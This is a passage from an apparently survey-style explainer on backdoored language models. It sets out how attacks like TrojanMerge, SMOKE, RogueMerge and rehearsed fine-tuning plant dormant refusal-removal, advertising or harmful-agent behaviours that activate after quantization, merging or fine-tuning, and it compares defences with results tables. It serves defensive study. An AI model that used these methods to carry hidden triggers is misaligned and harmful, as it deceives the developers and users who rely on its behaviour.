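Seo and colleagues tested all of these language-model repairs on the same attacked models. They used Qwen2.5 (1.5 and 3 billion weights), Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and three attacks: the 2024 method, the later Q-Misalign, and adversarial contrastive learning (ACL). Each attack targeted three behaviours (inserting a brand name, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones) in three quantization formats (INT8, NF4 and FP4). Each test used 150 prompts.

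The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B under ACL, the most persistent of the three attacks on this model. The first three numeric columns show attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three formats. The last column shows the change in MMLU score, averaged over all three attacks, in percentage points relative to the undefended quantized models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

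| Version of the model | Brand name inserted | Harmless request refused | Harmful request answered | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.0 | 3.3 | 14.9 | +3.7 |
| Quantized, no defence | 76.4 | 33.6 | 88.2 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 33.1 | +1.1 |
| FlipGuard | 0.0 | 16.7 | 22.7 | −2.9 |
| QVec | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| QuantGuard | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
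| L²QER | 1.1 | 49.6 | 53.1 | +2.7 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 0.0 | 5.6 | 2.4 | +1.7 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | +3.0 |

Under the other two attacks, every repair designed for security kept the attack success rate on this model at or below 12.3%. L²QER is a general method for reducing quantization error, which the researchers adapted to these formats for comparison. It recovered most of the lost MMLU score, but the model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. A repair can therefore bring a compressed model closer to the original on ordinary questions without removing the backdoor.

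Noise of 0.001 suppressed these attacks about as well as ReQOR. ReQOR's advantage here is mainly that the model keeps more of its general ability, because ReQOR reverses some of the ordinary damage from quantization while noise adds to it.

The averages can mislead, since a user runs only one format. FlipGuard's 22.7% for harmful requests is the average of 68% at INT8 and zero in the other two formats. QVec's zero in the same column is also less impressive than it looks, because the repair reduced the NF4 model's MMLU score from 63.9% to 24.5%. Guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions, and a model that weak cannot give much help with any request, harmful or not.

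This result is partly unfair to QVec. Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 throughout, while Yang and colleagues try several values and reject any that lowers accuracy too much. They would have rejected 0.3 in this case. But if every value lowers accuracy too much, their procedure sets α to zero and leaves the backdoor in place, as happened in one of their image tests.

QuantGuard's largest failure was on Gemma-2-2B under ACL, where the model still complied with 63% of harmful requests. Noise of 0.001 and both versions of ReQOR reduced this to zero. But the case is weak evidence against QuantGuard, because these attacked models scored only about 25% on MMLU even at full precision, so nobody would have wanted to use them. In the other 35 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, attacks succeeded at most 3.8% of the time after QuantGuard was applied.

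ReQOR also performed poorly in one case. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at INT8, ACL made the model refuse 54.7% of harmless requests. The complete ReQOR repair lowered this only to 30.7%, while QuantGuard lowered it to 1.3%.

### An attack that most repairs miss

The defences differ much more in how well they stop the outlier-based attack from *Widening the Gap*. Seo and colleagues tried it on three models, one for each behaviour, including a Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights. Without a defence, the attack worked in eight of nine combinations of model and format, with an average success rate of 68.2%. Noise of 0.001 reduced that rate to 58.7%, and QVec reduced it to 65.6%. With QuantGuard it was 69.4%, slightly higher than with no defence. ReQOR reduced it to 6.9% with 32 directions and to 0.3% with all of them.

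Noise, QVec and QuantGuard move weights to neighbouring values on the quantizer's grid. Seo and colleagues suggest that this attack distorts the grid itself. If so, choosing a neighbouring value would not restore what the quantizer destroyed. ReQOR makes its correction outside the grid, at higher precision. The 32-direction version of ReQOR was less reliable on the largest model, which still complied with 22.0% of harmful requests in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4.

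Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows that the defender will use ReQOR and designs around it, and they leave that to future work. The attacks they tested also need no trigger phrase, so the results don't show that a repair calibrated on ordinary prompts would remove a backdoor that only a rare phrase activates.

### Which repairs require knowledge of the attack

A defender normally doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor or what the backdoor would do. Seo and colleagues therefore classify defences by whether they use attack results to choose their final settings. In their classification, noise, FlipGuard and QVec do, while QuantGuard and ReQOR don't. QuantGuard needs more computation, though. In this comparison, it used gradient-based training on 1,000 ordinary examples.

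QVec partly depends on knowledge of the attack. The accuracy limits narrow down the possible values of α without it, but the procedure then picks the value with the lowest attack success, which a defender can't do without examples of the attack.

Noise may also need less tuning than the classification implies. A defender can rule out 0.01 using ordinary benchmarks, because it reduces these language models to guessing. Choosing between 0.001 and 0.0001 is harder, because 0.0001 gives better MMLU scores but leaves up to 47.6% attack success. Still, a fixed 0.001 kept average attack success at or below 11% for all four models under the three main attacks. It was less dependable when Yang and colleagues applied it to StarCoder-1B, an older coding model. In FP4, the attacked model wrote secure code 3.4% of the time. Noise raised that to 66.9% and QVec raised it to 90.0%, compared with 76.8% for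 the same model at full precision.

### The need for a trustworthy original

Every repair described here starts from the full-precision model and assumes that its behaviour is benign. If it isn't, a repair that restores the model's original computation also restores its harmful behaviour. Seo and colleagues excluded one attacked Gemma model from their averages because it already complied with 66.7% of harmful requests at full precision. After quantization to INT8 and the complete ReQOR repair, it complied with 70.7%.

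The defender must also trust the quantization software. In *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), the attacker plants the backdoor during quantization rather than in the released weights. Yang and colleagues state that QVec doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the quantization software.

Someone who has downloaded only a GGUF file can't use any of these repairs, because they don't have the full-precision model. Somebody else has already done the rounding, so they can't add noise before it, and they have no δ to reverse. They could convert the original release themselves, but it is several times larger than the file they need. The volunteer who makes the conversion is much better placed to make the repairs, because they have both versions and can compare them.

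The QVec, QuantGuard and ReQOR studies cover INT8, NF4 and FP4, but not the GGUF types that Egashira and colleagues showed to be vulnerable, so even the volunteer would be relying on an untested defence. Testing the finished file is the only defence in this section that a GGUF user can apply alone, and it has the limits already described.

### Quantization as a supposed cure

Quantization also has a reputation as a defence against ordinary backdoors. The reasoning is plausible because rounding disturbs every weight, so it might erase a fragile hidden behaviour while leaving robust abilities intact.

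Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, tested how quantization to four and eight bits affects backdoored vision-language models. On 50 samples, they measured how often the trigger still worked and how often the model's answers to clean inputs matched those of an unmodified model at the same precision. Quantization either left the backdoor intact or ruined the model.

One backdoored version of ShieldGemma 2, which screens images for banned content, kept a 100% attack success rate at both precisions and agreed with the clean model on at least 98% of ordinary inputs. Two backdoored versions of QwenGuard, another screening model, lost the backdoor at eight bits but produced malformed output for nearly every image. The unmodified models still worked after quantization, so the malformed output came from how rounding affected the backdoored weights.

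Measuring only attack success would have made some of these failures look like successful defences. When quantized to four bits, a backdoored Qwen2-VL that reads text in documents no longer produced the attacker's chosen answer, and it agreed with the clean model on 78% of ordinary inputs, but adding the trigger still corrupted every answer.

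## Backdoors that survive or activate when models are merged

Merging also has a reputation as a cure for ordinary backdoors, and the evidence for it is better than the evidence for quantization. The reason lies in the merging formula. In its simplest form, each model's task vector τ has its own multiplier λ, called the merging coefficient:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Task Arithmetic, the simplest method in wide use, applies this formula unchanged. TIES first sets the smallest entries of each task vector to zero, then finds whether positive or negative changes dominate at each position, and averages only the entries with the dominant sign. DARE sets entries to zero at random and scales up the rest to compensate.

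### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Suppose an attacker's fine-tuning makes a planted change of size 1.0, and the backdoor works only if more than 0.6 of that change is present. The backdoor works in the attacker's own model, which contains the full change. If someone merges that model with a coefficient of 0.5, only 0.5 of the change remains and the backdoor stops working. With a coefficient of 0.7, it still works.

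The person merging the models chooses the coefficient, usually to get good benchmark scores, and the attacker doesn't control it. Typical values are low. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.3 as the standard choice for Task Arithmetic, and a plain average of six models gives each a coefficient of about 0.17.

*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed using this dilution as a defence. The defender merges a suspect model with others from public hubs, normally by plain averaging, and expects the backdoor to weaken. The other models may contain backdoors too, as long as the triggers differ, because averaging dilutes each backdoor.

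Later experiments support the idea for ordinary backdoors. When Zhang and colleagues put older backdoors into image classifiers, the attacks succeeded almost every time in the original models but less than 20% of the time after merging. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) merged three fine-tunes of Llama-3-8B, one of which had an ordinary backdoor. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to zero under all four merging methods they tried.

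Merging doesn't reliably remove backdoors, though. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged two backdoored image classifiers with four clean ones. Even with the best available merging method, attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on the two backdoored models' tasks. The backdoor also spread to tasks from the clean models, such as reading house numbers. Yang, Tang and colleagues used a different attack from Zhang and colleagues and poisoned two models instead of one, and either change could explain the difference in results.

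### Backdoors designed to survive merging

BadMerging, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, was the first backdoor attack designed for merging. An ordinary backdoor's trigger works only because of what the attacker added to the model, so it stops working as the merging coefficient approaches zero. BadMerging starts with a trigger that already fools the clean base model, where the coefficient is zero. The attacker then trains their own model so that the same trigger also works at a coefficient of one and at the values in between. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in merged image classifiers. It could also affect tasks that other people's models had contributed, for example by making the merged model mistake a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

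Two later studies found conditions in which BadMerging does much worse. *LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang et al., 2024) showed that its success rate fell from about 98% to between 30% and 59% when the attacker trained only an adapter instead of the whole model. Training an adapter changes the weights much less, so the planted change is smaller before merging. LoBAM's own attack compensates by amplifying the difference between a poisoned model and a clean one, and it succeeded more than 98% of the time on one set of images. In the example above, an attacker who made the planted change 2.5 times as large would still have 0.75 of the original change after merging with a coefficient of 0.3.

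In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested BadMerging with the poisoned model more heavily diluted, merging one poisoned image classifier with nine clean ones trained for the same task. The attack succeeded 84.0% of the time on one set of images but 27.3% on another. Combining several backdoors into one raised these rates to almost 100% and 97.2%.

Neither BadMerging nor LoBAM worked well when Yuan and colleagues applied them to language models. BadMerging never succeeded. LoBAM almost never succeeded at a moderate level of amplification. At a higher level it always succeeded, but it reduced the attacker's model to a score of zero on its own task before merging, so nobody would have chosen to merge it.

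Yuan and colleagues' own attack, Merge Hijacking, also amplifies the planted change, but first removes many of its less important entries. The attacker then trains the model on an ordinary task so that it looks useful. In merged versions of Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 91.8% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on normal inputs stayed within 3.4 percentage points of a clean merge. Yuan and colleagues report that it also worked in a merge that included a mathematics model published by Nvidia. In the main tests, however, the models only sorted short texts into categories, and the attacker only aimed to make them output one fixed word.

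*RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as BadMerging, extended the work to models that write longer answers. Its attack trains the malicious model against many simulated merges, with varying coefficients and the interference from other models that would weaken the backdoor most. The experiments covered more than 170 merged models and six merging algorithms.

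According to the paper's summary, RogueMerge raises backdoor success "from 20% to 100%" compared with the best earlier attack, LoBAM. Those figures match the results on prompts similar to those the attacker had trained on, where LoBAM averaged 22.5% and RogueMerge 100%. On prompts from other tasks, RogueMerge was still clearly better, but the gap was smaller: LoBAM averaged 51.9% and RogueMerge 99.3%.

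Merge Hijacking scored zero in the same comparison, although its original paper reported more than 90%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate as a language model generates text, which can spoil an attack that must produce an exact string. Success on a classification task is therefore poor evidence that a backdoor will survive when the merged model has to generate text.

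RogueMerge's near-perfect rates come from Llama-3-8B. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the backdoor worked 73% of the time on familiar prompts and 88.7% on others. The attacker does not need to know exactly which base model the other models came from. The backdoor still worked 84.3% of the time when the others were fine-tuned from a version of Llama 3 further trained on astronomy.

Zhang and colleagues also used RogueMerge to make merged models easier to jailbreak, meaning that a cleverly worded request could get them to ignore their safety training. On familiar jailbreak prompts, the average success rate rose from 2% in clean merges to 77.3%. This version is not a backdoor in the usual sense because it has no secret trigger. Anyone who tried similar prompts on the attacker's model before merging would see the weakness. Dilution weakened the attack somewhat, with overall jailbreak success falling from 88%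 to 63.8% when the number of merged models increased to five.

### Models that are harmful only together

A backdoor that merely survives merging also works before merging, so a tester could still find it in the attacker's upload. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prevent this with MergeBackdoor, an attack in which each model appears harmless by itself and the backdoor appears only when someone merges them. The attacker must control every model in the merge, and the attack works only if someone chooses that combination.

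TrojanMerge, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, applies a similar idea to pairs of language models. It needs no trigger phrase, because the merged model simply stops refusing harmful requests. Let d be a change to the weights that disables refusals, and let r be a second change that hides the effect of d. One model receives d + r and the other d − r. An equal average of the two changes is

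½(d + r) + ½(d − r) = d

so the parts that hid the damage cancel out, and the damage remains. The difficult part is finding an r that hides the damage in both models without making either of them noticeably worse.

Li and colleagues tested three pairs of models, each with a safety-trained chat model and another instruction-tuned model from the same base model. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model answered.

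| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Chat model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
| Both originals, merged | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Both altered models, merged | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Merging clearly activates the attack. After merging, the altered pairs answered between 71.9% and 85.4% of the harmful requests, while merging the originals did not have this effect. But the paper's claim that the altered models are about as safe as their originals before merging holds for only three of the six. The Llama 2 chat model went from answering 3.1% of harmful requests to 26.3%, and the Llama 3 chat model from 1.0% to 23.3%. Anyone who compared these two models with their originals would have reason to reject them. A hub that applied one fixed limit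 to every upload might accept them, because the unaltered Mistral chat model already answers 25.0%.

The attack is best hidden in the Mistral pair on this measure, but the alterations also reduced the models' general ability. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two original Mistral models both scored 64.1% and the altered versions scored 48.1% and 49.7%. The Llama models lost between 5 and 10 points. Li and colleagues describe the losses as minimal, but a 15-point drop would put off most people who choose models by benchmark scores.

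The merged results are also close to a worst case, because wherever Li and colleagues did not specify a merging setting, they searched for the values that produced the most harmful answers. The attack depends on the two models having similar influence. When one Mistral model supplied 90% of the merge, the rate fell to 46.9%. Reducing the whole combined change to 40% of its original size lowered the Llama 3 rate to 20.0%, and having DARE delete 80% of the entries lowered it to 14.2%.

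### One model close to a safety boundary

An attack is much easier if a single malicious model can turn harmful when someone merges it with benign ones. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this in October 2026 with an attack called SMOKE. The attacker publishes a model that supposedly specialises in safety, and a developer merges it with other models, hoping to make the result safer. The merged model then answers harmful requests that contain a trigger phrase.

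To see how this could work, consider all the possible settings of a model's weights. In some of them, which make up a safe region, the model refuses harmful requests even if the trigger is present. Chen and colleagues place the malicious model inside this region but close to its boundary. Merging shifts the weights by some amount ν:

θ_merged = θ_attacker + ν

Merging shifts the attacker's model by adding changes from the other models, and it may also scale down the attacker's own task vector. If this shift carries the model across the boundary, the backdoor activates. Dilution doesn't hinder this attack, because the attack relies on the shift that merging causes.

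The paper proves that such a model must lie within a distance ρ of the boundary, where ρ is the maximum length of the shift. This is because a straight line from a point inside the region to a point outside it must cross the boundary, and this line is at most ρ long. The paper also proves, under mild assumptions, that a suitable starting point exists for at least one possible shift.

A real attacker doesn't know which shift will occur, so a point that suits only one shift isn't enough. SMOKE trains the malicious model against simulated shifts, concentrating on those that make the backdoor hardest to activate. A second theorem gives an upper limit on how much worse the attack can do on merges not used in training, and this limit tightens as more shifts are simulated. The limit contains unspecified constants, so it doesn't guarantee any particular success rate, and the evidence that SMOKE works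 on unfamiliar merges comes from the experiments.

Those experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. For each, Chen and colleagues merged the malicious model with one or two benign fine-tunes, using Task Arithmetic, TIES and DARE, and tested 120 harmful requests. The malicious model alone answered none of them, with or without the trigger. After merging, the models answered 85.8% to 95.8% of requests with the trigger. Clean merges never answered more than 7%.

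The attacked model could look safer than the original, like the doctored coding model described earlier, which wrote safer code at full precision. Without a trigger, the original Llama answered 8.3% of the harmful requests and the malicious version answered none.

Without the trigger, the merged Llama models answered between 8.3% and 17.5% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% for clean merges, so a developer who merged the same models with and without the suspect one might notice the difference. The Qwen merges refused every harmful request that lacked the trigger, so they gave no such sign of the backdoor. These rates come from an automatic keyword check of the answers, which is a cruder measure than having someone judge whether each answer is harmful.

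A model is unlikely to end up in this position by accident. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning would rarely bring a model so close to the boundary. When they removed the search for the most difficult shifts from their own attack, its success rate after merging never exceeded 12.5%.

### Testing before and after the merge

The most useful result for defenders comes from BEAT, which detects requests that contain a trigger. It joins each suspicious request to a harmful test question and measures how much the model's output changes. A working trigger in the request also weakens the model's refusal of the test question, so the change should be unusually large.

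Chen and colleagues gave BEAT 100 harmful requests with the trigger and 100 without it. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that BEAT rates a random request with the trigger as more suspicious than a random one without it. A score of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

| Base model | Malicious model alone | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2 | 94.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.4 | 96.3 |
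| Qwen-3.5-9B | 51.1 | 100.0 |

BEAT's accuracy was therefore close to chance on the malicious model before merging and very high afterwards. Before merging, the trigger has no effect on whether the model refuses, so any detector that relies on the model's behaviour, not just BEAT, has almost nothing to detect.

Testing again after merging is worthwhile, but the BEAT result doesn't show that a quick test before release would be enough. The researchers already knew the trigger and put it in half of the requests. A developer would have to guess it, because BEAT can't flag a trigger that nobody has sent. BEAT is better suited to monitoring requests once the merged model is in use. A later section compares it with detectors that search for unknown triggers.

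TrojanMerge is far easier to catch at this stage, because its merged models answer most harmful requests without any trigger.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to give an untrusted model a smaller coefficient in the merge. This works against Merge Hijacking, but it also weakens the abilities the developer wanted from the model. When Yuan and colleagues made the malicious model's coefficient small enough to suppress the backdoor, accuracy on that model's own task fell towards chance. A coefficient of 0.2, well below the one-third used in an equal three-model merge, still left attack success high.

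Other defences try to remove only the harmful part. Defence-Aware Merging, which Yang and colleagues developed for image classifiers, finds weights that are especially sensitive to artificial disturbances resembling a trigger and resets them to their values in the base model. Compared with existing merging methods, it reduced attack success by 2 to 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by only about one point. However, when attacks succeed more than 70% of the time, a 10-point reduction doesn't make the merged model safe.

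Pawlak and colleagues tried subtraction. They define a backdoor vector as the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model trained for the same task:

b = θ_backdoored − θ_clean

The defender doesn't have the attacker's backdoor vector, so they create a simple backdoor of their own, with a white square as the trigger, and subtract its vector during merging. This can help against an unknown attack because different backdoors sometimes change the weights in similar ways. The defense reduced BadMerging's success rate from 84.0% to 66.8% on one set of images and from 27.3% to 20.7% on the other, and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. It barely affected the stronger attack that combines several backdoors, which still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the first set. Pawlak and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their approach applies to language models.

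Zhang and colleagues tested several defences against RogueMerge on language models, including norm clipping, which limits the overall size of each task vector. They measured usefulness as the merged model's average performance as a percentage of the base model's. The attacked merge scored 132%, higher than the clean merge's 123%, because RogueMerge also trains for good performance.

| Limit on task vectors | Backdoor success (%) | Usefulness (%) |
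|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 132 |
| Loose | 80.0 | 130 |
| Medium | 40.5 | 123 |
| Tight | 0.0 | 112 |

The tight limit eliminated the backdoor and left a model that was still better than the base, though with only about half the improvement of a clean merge. Zhang and colleagues call this trade-off prohibitive, which seems too strong, since a developer with good reason to distrust one of the models might accept it. A more serious weakness is that clipping is less effective against some other attacks. A version of RogueMerge that makes models reveal their hidden instructions still succeeded 66% of the time under the tight limit, down from 78%.

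Fine-tuning the suspect model on clean data before merging barely weakened the backdoor, which still worked 98.3% of the time. Distillation from a smaller, clean model reduced that to 59.8%. Comparing the task vectors with one another didn't reveal the malicious one, because it differed from the rest no more than the benign ones did.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to block Merge Hijacking while the merged model was running. Having another language model paraphrase every input removed some triggers and reduced attack success from 100% to between 38% and 45%. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by less than two points, but the developer has to pay for a second model to process every request. They also tested CleanGen, which compares the model's output with that of a trusted reference model and replaces suspicious tokens. It stopped the attack completely when the attacker wanted one fixed word, but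 lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 9 to 28 points. Attack success stayed at 70% or more when the attacker wanted the model to give the wrong category, which looks like a normal answer.

Li and colleagues tested a merging method that uses safety examples to choose the coefficients. Given their two altered models, it put nearly all the weight on one. They count this as a failure because the developer no longer gets a balanced merge. But such a merge should behave much like the altered model that dominates it. In their tests, the altered models on their own answered between 3% and 29% of harmful requests, far fewer than the merged pairs did. The method may therefore have prevented most of the harm while losing the second model's skills.

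## Backdoors that activate when a model is fine-tuned or distilled

The SMOKE attack places a model close to a safety boundary and works because merging moves the model's weights. Fine-tuning also moves them, in a direction that depends on the user's data. An attacker can prepare a model for that movement, but this is only one of several ways backdoors and fine-tuning interact, and results for one interaction often don't apply to another.

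| Situation | Published model | What the user does | Where the backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fine-tune or adapter contains a backdoor | Misbehaves if the trigger appears | Runs it | In the published model |
| A base model's backdoor survives training | Misbehaves if the trigger appears | Fine-tunes it | Before and after fine-tuning |
| A base model turns harmful when fine-tuned | Behaves normally | Fine-tunes it | Only in the fine-tuned model |
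| A teacher passes on a dormant backdoor | Behaves normally, even with the trigger | Distils a student from it | Only in the student |

### Fine-tunes and adapters that already contain a backdoor

Someone who publishes a fine-tune or an adapter can train a backdoor into it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) did this to Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that they ran as an agent with tools. They trained either the whole model or an adapter. The triggers were ordinary features of a task, such as the language of a request or a mention of a particular place. The planted actions included deleting a file, changing a bank password and transferring money. The agent took the planted action close to 100% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent.

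An adapter can carry a serious backdoor even though it is tiny compared with its base model. The disguised adapters that Li and colleagues built for quantized models are harder to catch because they look normal when attached to a full-precision base model.

As long as the adapter is a separate file, a user can delete it and get the original base model back. If the uploader has added it to the base weights and published only the merged weights, the user has to get a trusted copy of the base model and start again.

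### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Training on clean data may not remove a backdoor from the base model. The best-known early evidence for this is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for better answers) and adversarial training (which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it). The backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately.

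*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to replicate the result, which had mixed results. The researchers trained five Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights, to repeat a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate stopped the behaviour in three models and mostly stopped it in a fourth. The fifth, one of the smaller models, kept its backdoor through both treatments. The researchers also tried backdoored models from three other sources, including one made with an adapter, and fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all of them with little downside.

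Training a model to talk like a pirate suppressed the backdoor without removing it, and the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in ordinary fine-tuning and returned as the same training continued, so a test that finds no backdoor partway through is weak evidence that the finished model has none. The treatments also used unusually large training steps and reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount.

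Ordinary training is the more realistic test of whether a backdoor survives, because a developer who builds a product on someone else's model isn't trying to remove one. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three coding models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker. They then trained each model as a developer might, first by fine-tuning on successful coding sessions and then by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. They also tested a version that the attacker had trained further before release to help the backdoor survive. The ordinary backdoor worked every time before the developer's training. The table shows how often each version worked afterwards, in percent.

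| Size of model | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | Reinforced backdoor, after fine-tuning | Reinforced, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Nearly all the weakening of the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a change of one or two points isn't meaningful. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of real software tasks, while the backdoored versions solved 6.7% and 5.3% on release, so a developer who checked would be unlikely to choose either. The smaller models solved none of the tasks even without a backdoor, so this test couldn't show whether the backdoor made them worse.

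Other backdoors survive fine-tuning better, even without reinforcement. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model backdoored to reveal its hidden instructions still did so about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news-sorting task. It scored 91.55% on that task, against 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the backdoor was not detectable from the task score.

Huang and colleagues tested a defense in which the defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the attacker's unknown one too. Planting the known backdoor erased the attacker's in about 56% of 115 experiments. Sometimes the attacker's trigger remained active but set off the defender's planted action. After the defender trained the known backdoor away, the attacker's worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 follow-up runs. This is far better than ordinary fine-tuning, but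 it doesn't guarantee that the defense will work on any one model.

### Rehearsing the user's fine-tuning

All of those backdoors are already active in the published model. *Watch Your Steps*, by Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2025), presents one that stays dormant, so the model behaves well until a user fine-tunes it on harmless data. The study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

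The attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning in advance. They briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary instructions, measure how strongly the copy shows the harmful behaviour, and adjust the original so that the next simulated fine-tuning produces more of it. Throughout, a second objective keeps the original's answers close to those of a well-behaved reference model. The attacker also runs the simulation with small random changes to the weights, because a real user's training won't match the simulated one.

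An attacker who targets quantization can test the actual conversion in advance, but one who targets fine-tuning cannot, because they haven't seen the user's dataset. They can only make the backdoor likely to activate across many possible kinds of training, so results vary.

The strongest results came from an attack that removes a model's refusals. The researchers fine-tuned normal and attacked versions of two Llama models on four public datasets, and another language model judged their answers to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version answered in violation of safety policies.

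| Model | Before fine-tuning | General instructions | Code | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, normal | 13.9 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 19.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, attacked | 14.2 | 51.5 | 82.8 | 93.0 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, normal | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, attacked | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

A safety test run before fine-tuning could not have distinguished the attacked models from the normal ones, but after fine-tuning the attacked models were far worse on every dataset.

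The advertising attack, which aimed to make the model mention a fast-food brand, worked less consistently. Before fine-tuning, the attacked models mentioned the brand in 0.3% of answers. Afterwards, Microsoft's Phi-2 mentioned it in 65.3% of answers if the user had trained it on mathematics, but in only 0.6% if the user had trained it on general instructions. For Llama-3.2-1B, the rate ranged from 0.1% to 48.3% depending on the training data. Normal models almost never mentioned the brand after the same training. An attack that makes models refuse harmless requests was weaker still. After training on mathematics, the attacked Llama refused 25.2% of these requests, compared with 3.1% for the normal model. The attack had no effect on Llama after training on code or general instructions.

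Gloaguen and colleagues suggest that the user's data sometimes counteracts the planted behaviour, because examples of direct, helpful answers train a model not to advertise or refuse. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point and describes the limits of the attack as unsettled.

The attacked models also scored lower on several benchmarks. In the advertising attack, Phi-2's score on a science test fell from 76.3% to 66.5%. In the attack on refusals, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 56.7% to 42.7% on coding and from 68.5% to 56.4% on school mathematics, although it gained almost seven points on the science test. The paper describes the effect on benchmarks as small, which seems inconsistent with a 14-point loss in coding.

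An attacker can give people a reason to download a backdoored model by making it better at a task they care about. The researchers improved one attacked model's Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and it scored 48% on a Galician benchmark against 42% for an ordinary version. The model included advertising in 1.4% of its answers on release and in 92.3% after a user fine-tuned it on medical questions.

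### How far the attack depends on the user's choices

The main experiments updated every weight and used settings close to the defaults of Hugging Face's training software. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the user's choices one at a time, using the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B and repeating each run five times. With the usual settings, advertising appeared in 12.7% to 43.6% of answers, depending on the dataset. When the user trained an adapter instead of the whole model, it appeared in 0.2% to 8.8%. With larger or smaller training steps, it appeared in less than 5%. After training for five times as long, it still appeared in 8.2% to 31.1%.

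The paper calls this strong robustness, which seems generous. Across 27 combinations of nine changes to the usual settings and three datasets, advertising exceeded 10% in only six. Many people fine-tune with adapters because they can't afford anything else, and this attack would mostly fail on their models. The researchers didn't repeat these tests for the attack on refusals, which had worked on every dataset and may well be more robust.

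They also stopped at models of three billion weights, because the rehearsals need a lot of computing. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents and to models of up to eight billion weights. After harmless fine-tuning, the attacked agents took harmful actions in up to 93.9% of tests. The behaviour spread to kinds of action the attacker had not trained, and one model could hide several harmful behaviours that the same fine-tuning activated together.

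The method does not transfer easily to every kind of model. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) tested it on image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers for other software to use. In one setting, the method's success rate fell by 97.9 percentage points after fine-tuning, so the backdoor was plainly visible beforehand and then disappeared. The paper's own attack reached success rates of up to 97%, but the attacker has to guess roughly what task the user has in mind and collect similar pictures.

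Fine-tuning can also set off an attack designed for other changes that users make to models, such as the one presented in *All-in-One* (2026). When the researchers fine-tuned an attacked Llama-3.1-8B on encyclopedia text, one planted behaviour appeared in 93% of tests within 100 steps. On a coding dataset, the same behaviour peaked at 14% and then vanished.

### When harmless training causes the same symptom

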